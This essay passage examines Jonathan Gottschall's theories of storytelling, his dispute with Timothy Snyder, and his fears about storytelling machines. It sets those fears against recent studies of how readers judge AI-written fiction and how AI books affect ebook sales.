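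Kirkus Reviews called *The Story Paradox* "thoughtful and entertaining", while Publishers Weekly found it tedious and self-contradictory. Gottschall's proposed remedy is to stop turning people into villains. He applies this even to the Nazis, who he says had the "moral misfortune" to be born into a culture that mistook bad for good. Yet he likens Donald Trump to Voldemort, the dark wizard in *Harry Potter*, as McHugh points out in *Author advocates empathy yet for Trump he can find none*. This is inconsistent, though it supports Gottschall's view that the habit of casting people as villains is hard to break.

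### The average story

In the book Gottschall quoted a statistic that later caused him trouble. It came from *Examining the arc of 100,000 stories*, a post on the blog Variance Explained. In it, the data scientist David Robinson analysed 112,000 English-language Wikipedia plot summaries of books, films, television episodes and video games. He divided each summary into ten equal parts and pooled the words from all the first tenths, all the second tenths and so on. He then calculated an average score for each tenth, using a list that scores words as positive or negative.

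The average was negative throughout and sank until about 80 to 90 per cent of the way through. It then recovered, as words like "reunited" and "happily" became more common. Robinson summed up the average story as "Things get worse and worse until at the last minute they get better."

An average of this kind describes the whole collection but doesn't show how many stories follow the pattern. Suppose 60 stories in 100 end with a rise of two points and the other 40 end with a fall of one. The average ends with a rise of 0.8, even though 40 of the stories end with a fall. Robinson's summaries also came from Wikipedia in one language, so they can't show what stories humans in general tell each other.

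In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) tracked the emotional tone of each of 1,327 books, mostly fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. They then grouped books with similar patterns. In one of their analyses, the tone fell and then rose in 30 per cent of the books, much like Robinson's average. But it mostly fell in 32 per cent, and fell, rose and fell again in 31 per cent. By this measure, more than six books in ten ended on a decline.

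However, word counts are only a rough guide to plot. One of the books closest to the pure "tragedy" shape was *Lady Susan*, Jane Austen's comic short novel about a scheming widow. The two collections also differ, since the Wikipedia one includes many recent films and television episodes. Even so, Robinson's average can't be treated as a universal structure.

### The quarrel with Timothy Snyder

The historian Timothy Snyder reviewed *The Story Paradox* in The New York Times at the end of December 2021. History News Network's *Is the Narrative Impulse Dangerous (Review)?* reprints part of the review, which was so hostile that people on Twitter described it as a killing. The Times then printed protests by Pinker and Gottschall (2022) in *Letters to the Editor From Steven Pinker, Jonathan Gottschall, and Others*. Pinker mainly defended two of his own books, which Snyder had attacked in passing.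 In March 2022 Quillette published a longer reply by Gottschall, *Anatomy of a Murder*.

Snyder accused Gottschall of avoiding research. He mocked a scene in which Gottschall leafs through the indexes of psychology textbooks and, in Snyder's telling, decides that nobody has ever studied how stories work. Gottschall answered that the book is full of citations to other people's research, and that in the scene he was complaining that mainstream psychology has neglected that research. Gottschall is right here, since his account of heroes and villains draws on Boehm, Dunbar and others.

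Snyder also reduced the universal grammar to the claim that everything gets worse until it gets better, and listed works that don't fit, among them *Hamlet* and *Madame Bovary*. Gottschall replied that this was Robinson's average, not his own grammar, and compared the list to naming some very tall women to refute the claim that men are taller on average. He was right that Snyder had misdescribed him. But tall women would refute a claim that all men are taller than all women, and a grammar called universal can fairly be tested by looking for exceptions. His actual grammar covers *Hamlet*, whose hero has a problem, but only because it rules out so little. The part about heroes who hold their group together is more specific, and it fits Emma Bovary badly.

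Snyder said that Hannah Arendt had made Gottschall's sensible points decades earlier and that the idea of stories telling us came from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Gottschall doesn't address this in his replies. He told readers of Quillette that he would spare them a full rebuttal.

Snyder's fourth charge was that Gottschall dismisses history as a projection of the present onto the past and then cites a history book that suits him. Gottschall repeated this in his reply as an example of caricature but did not explain what was wrong with it. The friendly review in Kirkus Reviews describes his view of history similarly, so Snyder did not invent it. Gottschall could say that the facts in a history book may be sound even when the historian has arranged them into a misleading story. But he would still need a way to tell good histories from bad ones, and calling them all stories doesn't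 give him one.

Snyder and Gottschall also accused each other of living in a story. Snyder wrote that Gottschall had cast himself as a heroic scholar fighting a tribe of left-wing academics. Gottschall replied that Snyder had invented a villain named Jonathan Gottschall so that readers could enjoy seeing him punished. He attributed the review to Snyder's dislike of scientific approaches to the humanities and of criticism of the left. His main evidence, that Snyder had also attacked Pinker, is weak.

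Gottschall said Snyder's review was a fine illustration of his thesis, but a harsh review can be unfair for many reasons, including haste. The useful part of his reply is his check of Snyder's claims against the book, and that check doesn't depend on any theory about heroes and villains.

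## How did he come to write about storytelling machines, and how has his fear fared?

Gottschall has described three dangers in storytelling technology. In 2012 he worried that people would become so absorbed in virtual stories that they would neglect their real lives, in 2015 that machines would make better art than people do, and in 2021 that people would use new technology to deceive and divide one another. Only the 2015 worry depends on machines becoming good artists. Human designers can make a game that takes over its players' lives, and a fake video can fool voters without being good art.

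### The holodeck

*The Storytelling Animal* is mostly cheerful about stories, but in it Gottschall also warned that story might take over human life "completely". When Konnikova asked him about this for Scientific American, he gave the example of the holodeck, a room in *Star Trek* that can simulate anything realistically. Characters use it to live out a romance or a detective novel as the heroine or hero. Gottschall asked why anyone who could live any story they wanted would "ever want to stop being god", and he thought the show's creators had underplayed the holodeck's destructive potential.

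In an interview with the games magazine Kill Screen, he gave an evolutionary reason for the worry. A strong appetite for stories was adaptive when they were scarce and hearing one meant finding a person to tell it. People now have the same appetite and an endless supply, as they do with food. He saw a preview in the online fantasy game *World of Warcraft*, where some men he knew were "juggernauts" but nobodies in the real world. He thought that in 20 or 30 years even successful people might prefer to be kings in a virtual world. When the interviewer asked what an epidemic of too much story would look like, he said he hadn't thought about it.

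The holodeck also fits awkwardly with his theory of stories. He had argued that stories everywhere are about trouble and that nobody tells tales of paradise, yet he told Kill Screen that people with a holodeck could "live in paradise". When the interviewer raised the problem, Gottschall answered that the lives people want differ from the stories they like. That is true, but it means that people living in a holodeck paradise would not be using it for stories in his sense. If they did use it for stories, they would meet plenty of trouble and might be glad to come out. The attraction he described to Kill Screen was mostly power and status.

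### "The Rise of Storytelling Machines"

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *The Rise of Storytelling Machines*, Gottschall (2015) replied by asking whether we should want computers to succeed as storytellers.

Gottschall began with how people learn to write. Manuals tell aspiring writers to read many great stories until they develop a feel for how stories work. Then, if they have some imagination, they make the old ways seem new. He could easily picture a computer learning through the same "immersion, assimilation, and recombination", only much faster. He admitted that the computer stories of the time were "bumbling, boring, soulless", but human art had crude beginnings too, and machines would not need eons to improve.

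Gottschall was less troubled by the thought that robots might someday take over the world than by "the probable rise of art-making machines". He thought that art, perhaps more than anything else, set people apart from other living things, and that it was the achievement they took most pride in. Human history was full of nastiness, he argued, but people had at least written some really good plays and songs. If nobody needed humans to make art, he asked, "then what the hell would we be for?"

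Gottschall conceded that a world with more great art might not be worse to live in, though the thought still made him glum. He considered himself a hard-bitten materialist, yet he hoped that body and spirit were separate after all, or at least that art was too complex for a machine to replicate. He didn't mind machines calculating better than us or passing for human in conversation. But once their stories were "more gripping and poignant than ours", he thought, we would have to admit that we were only art machines ourselves, and "outdated and inferior models at that".

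### Would better machines make us unnecessary?

Even if machines make better art than people, people may still be needed to make it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and people still play chess and watch others play. Gottschall's own training as a fighter is a similar example. In *The Professor in the Cage*, published the same year as the essay, he wrote about preparing for a fight that nobody needed him to have. The training wasn't pointless, even though he was never going to be among the world's best fighters.

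His own account of storytelling also counts against the fear. Most of the storytelling he counted in 2012 was daydreams, dreams and make-believe, which people produce for themselves whether or not they are good at it. People also don't always want the best story available, as when a child asks her father for one at bedtime. If stories bind groups together, as he later argued, it may matter that the storyteller belongs to the group.

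A machine's success at writing would not show that people are art machines, just as an aeroplane's speed does not show that birds are inferior aeroplanes. A materialist already believes that people are machines of some kind, and a computer that writes well gives him little new reason to think so. It would be a blow to someone who thinks only a spirit can make art. That may be why Gottschall, who half hoped there was such a spirit, found the idea painful.

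His argument about pride is more convincing. If people are proud of art partly because nothing else can make it, machines that make good art would take away some of that pride, even if people go on writing and singing. Professional writers also have a practical problem, since they need other people to want their work. How serious this is depends on how well machines write and on whether readers care who wrote a story.

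### Readers who don't know the author

Gottschall expected that machines would soon "all be acing their Turing tests". In the usual version of the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that, after five-minute conversations, judges took the AI language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person. It did much worse without those instructions. Gottschall's prediction has held up reasonably well, though "all" was too strong.

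Stories mattered more to him, and researchers have now tested those too. In August 2026 TIME and The Guardian covered *Bot or not*, a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. In the main experiment, each participant read one short story, by a human or by ChatGPT, and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the 1,682 participants rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement.

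In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from. They did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

These differences are modest and come from very few stories. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) that the researchers used three human stories and three AI versions based on them. The results therefore depend heavily on which three human stories they picked. ChatGPT also had a human story to start from, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could have produced a good one by itself.

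The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a less formal contest with stronger human opponents. As PC Gamer reported in *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, he posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess which ones AI had written. The human entries came from award-winning authors. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 readers took part, mostly Lawrence's fans, and AI had written three of the four stories they liked best, including the winner.

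Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested style as well as quality. They asked writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write up to 450 words in the manner of one of 50 celebrated authors. These included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

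The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each author's complete works. The table gives the results as odds ratios. A figure above 1 means readers favoured the AI passages, and a figure below 1 means they favoured the human ones.

| Readers | AI system | Style | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Instructions only | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| General | Instructions only | 1.06 | 1.82 |
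| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 5.42 |

When the models had only instructions, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. General readers had no clear preference on style but thought the AI wrote better. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI's writing too. The researchers estimated that experts would choose the fine-tuned AI's passage for quality 58 per cent of the time, and general readers 70 per cent.

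This is close to what Gottschall predicted. Training a model on one writer's books removed much of the cliché that had put the experts off, at a median cost of $81 per author. However, training on more of a writer's work made no noticeable difference, so "lots of them" may matter less for a model already trained on so much text.

The contest was also slightly odd for the humans, because they were imitating somebody else, and nobody tested whether their own best work would have beaten the imitation Rushdie. General readers barely agreed with one another about quality, so their average preference hides very different tastes. But all three models date from 2024, and their successors are much more capable.

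Some of the evidence is less flattering to AI. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study of more than 50,000 AI stories by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind. They found that the AI stories had tidy, single-track plots and overexplained their themes, while human stories had more complicated timelines and made the protagonist's choices more morally ambiguous. Readers could easily miss these differences after only one or two AI stories, which may be why the participants in *Bot or not* guessed so badly.

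The finding fits Gottschall's theory that stories everywhere involve a problem and a judgement of the characters. AI stories apparently follow this pattern more plainly than human ones do. In the terms of his 2015 essay, the models have learned the old ways but are not so good at making them seem new.

### Readers who do

Sears and Weisberg told half their readers that a human had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers gave higher ratings when they believed the author was human, by about 3 per cent according to Il Foglio. This difference is smaller than the AI stories' lead. If the two effects simply add up, an honestly labelled AI story would still be rated slightly higher than an honestly labelled human one.

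Others have found the same prejudice. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people rated a story lower if they thought AI had written it, even when a person had. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton CDH, 2025) reports an experiment in which 556 people and several language models compared passages in various styles. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels, and both the people and the models rated the same text differently depending on its supposed author. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes further research in which this bias proved very hard to overcome.

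But people who rate a story lower because they think an AI wrote it may still want to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI, then measured how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. Johnson (2025) wrote in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* that most people invested the same amount of time and money under either label. Writers can take some comfort in knowing that people value human authorship, but the results offer little reassurance to those trying to make a living from it.

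### What has happened to sales

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at what people buy. They ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published ebooks, mostly romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction, released between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped to write them.

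Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles but only 12 per cent of early sales. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing at the start of 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning of them sold 80,431 copies.

Over the same period, revenue per book with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genres. The researchers compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025, counting advance orders and the first 90 days of sales. Revenue rose by 35 per cent in the other genre, fantasy and horror, which AI had reached last and least. This suggests that AI books are taking sales from the others, but eight genres is a small sample, and something else may have changed in them. The detection software may also have missed some AI books. In the 2025 experiment on famous authors' styles, a leading detector flagged only 3 per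 cent of the fine-tuned passages.

Gottschall feared that machines would displace human artists by outperforming them. In this market, books with a lot of AI text sell worse on average, but they are so cheap to produce that their numbers alone can hurt human writers.

### Fletcher and Chun on computers and novels

Literary scholars were separately debating whether computers could write literature. In 2021 Angus Fletcher, who had summarized Kramnick's objections to literary Darwinism, argued in the journal *Narrative* that they never would. A computer's processor carries out logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT. Fletcher argued that logic deals in timeless relations, such as one thing equalling another, while stories depend on one thing causing another. He thought human neurons could reason about causes but computers could not, however fast they became.

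Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins of Kenyon College replied in the same journal that Fletcher had misunderstood modern AI. Their argument was stronger, because weather forecasting programs use the same logical operations to model how Monday's storm causes Tuesday's flood. The simplicity of a processor's steps therefore doesn't limit what a program can represent. Fletcher's doubts about novels are harder to dismiss, since the researchers found AI stories weakest in plot and time, and nobody in the blind comparisons had to read a whole novel.

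### Deepfakes and tailored stories

In *The Story Paradox*, Gottschall worried more about what people would do with the technology. According to the book's description at the bookseller Hugendubel, he declined a 2012 invitation from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to a conference on STORYNET. This was a plan to map how stories affect the brain and use the results to make people more compliant with military initiatives.

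According to the same description, he thought divisive stories had been a manageable problem for most of history. He worried about a "story explosion" brought on by virtual reality, personalised news feeds, stories that viewers can tailor as they watch, and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people). He feared these could destroy the shared reality everyone depends on. Virtual reality had also worried him in 2012, when he imagined people choosing their own stories, but by 2021 he was also thinking about propagandists choosing stories for them.

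Some recent evidence supports part of this. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions a German study from July 2026 in which AI imitations of political debaters came across as more "authentic, relevant and coherent" than the real ones. But an imitation can seem authentic without changing anyone's mind, and showing that shared reality is collapsing would take far more evidence.

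*The Story Paradox* came out about a year before ChatGPT, and Gottschall does not seem to have published anything about AI since. His home page lists no newer book and doesn't mention AI. It is unclear whether he is still glum about storytelling machines.
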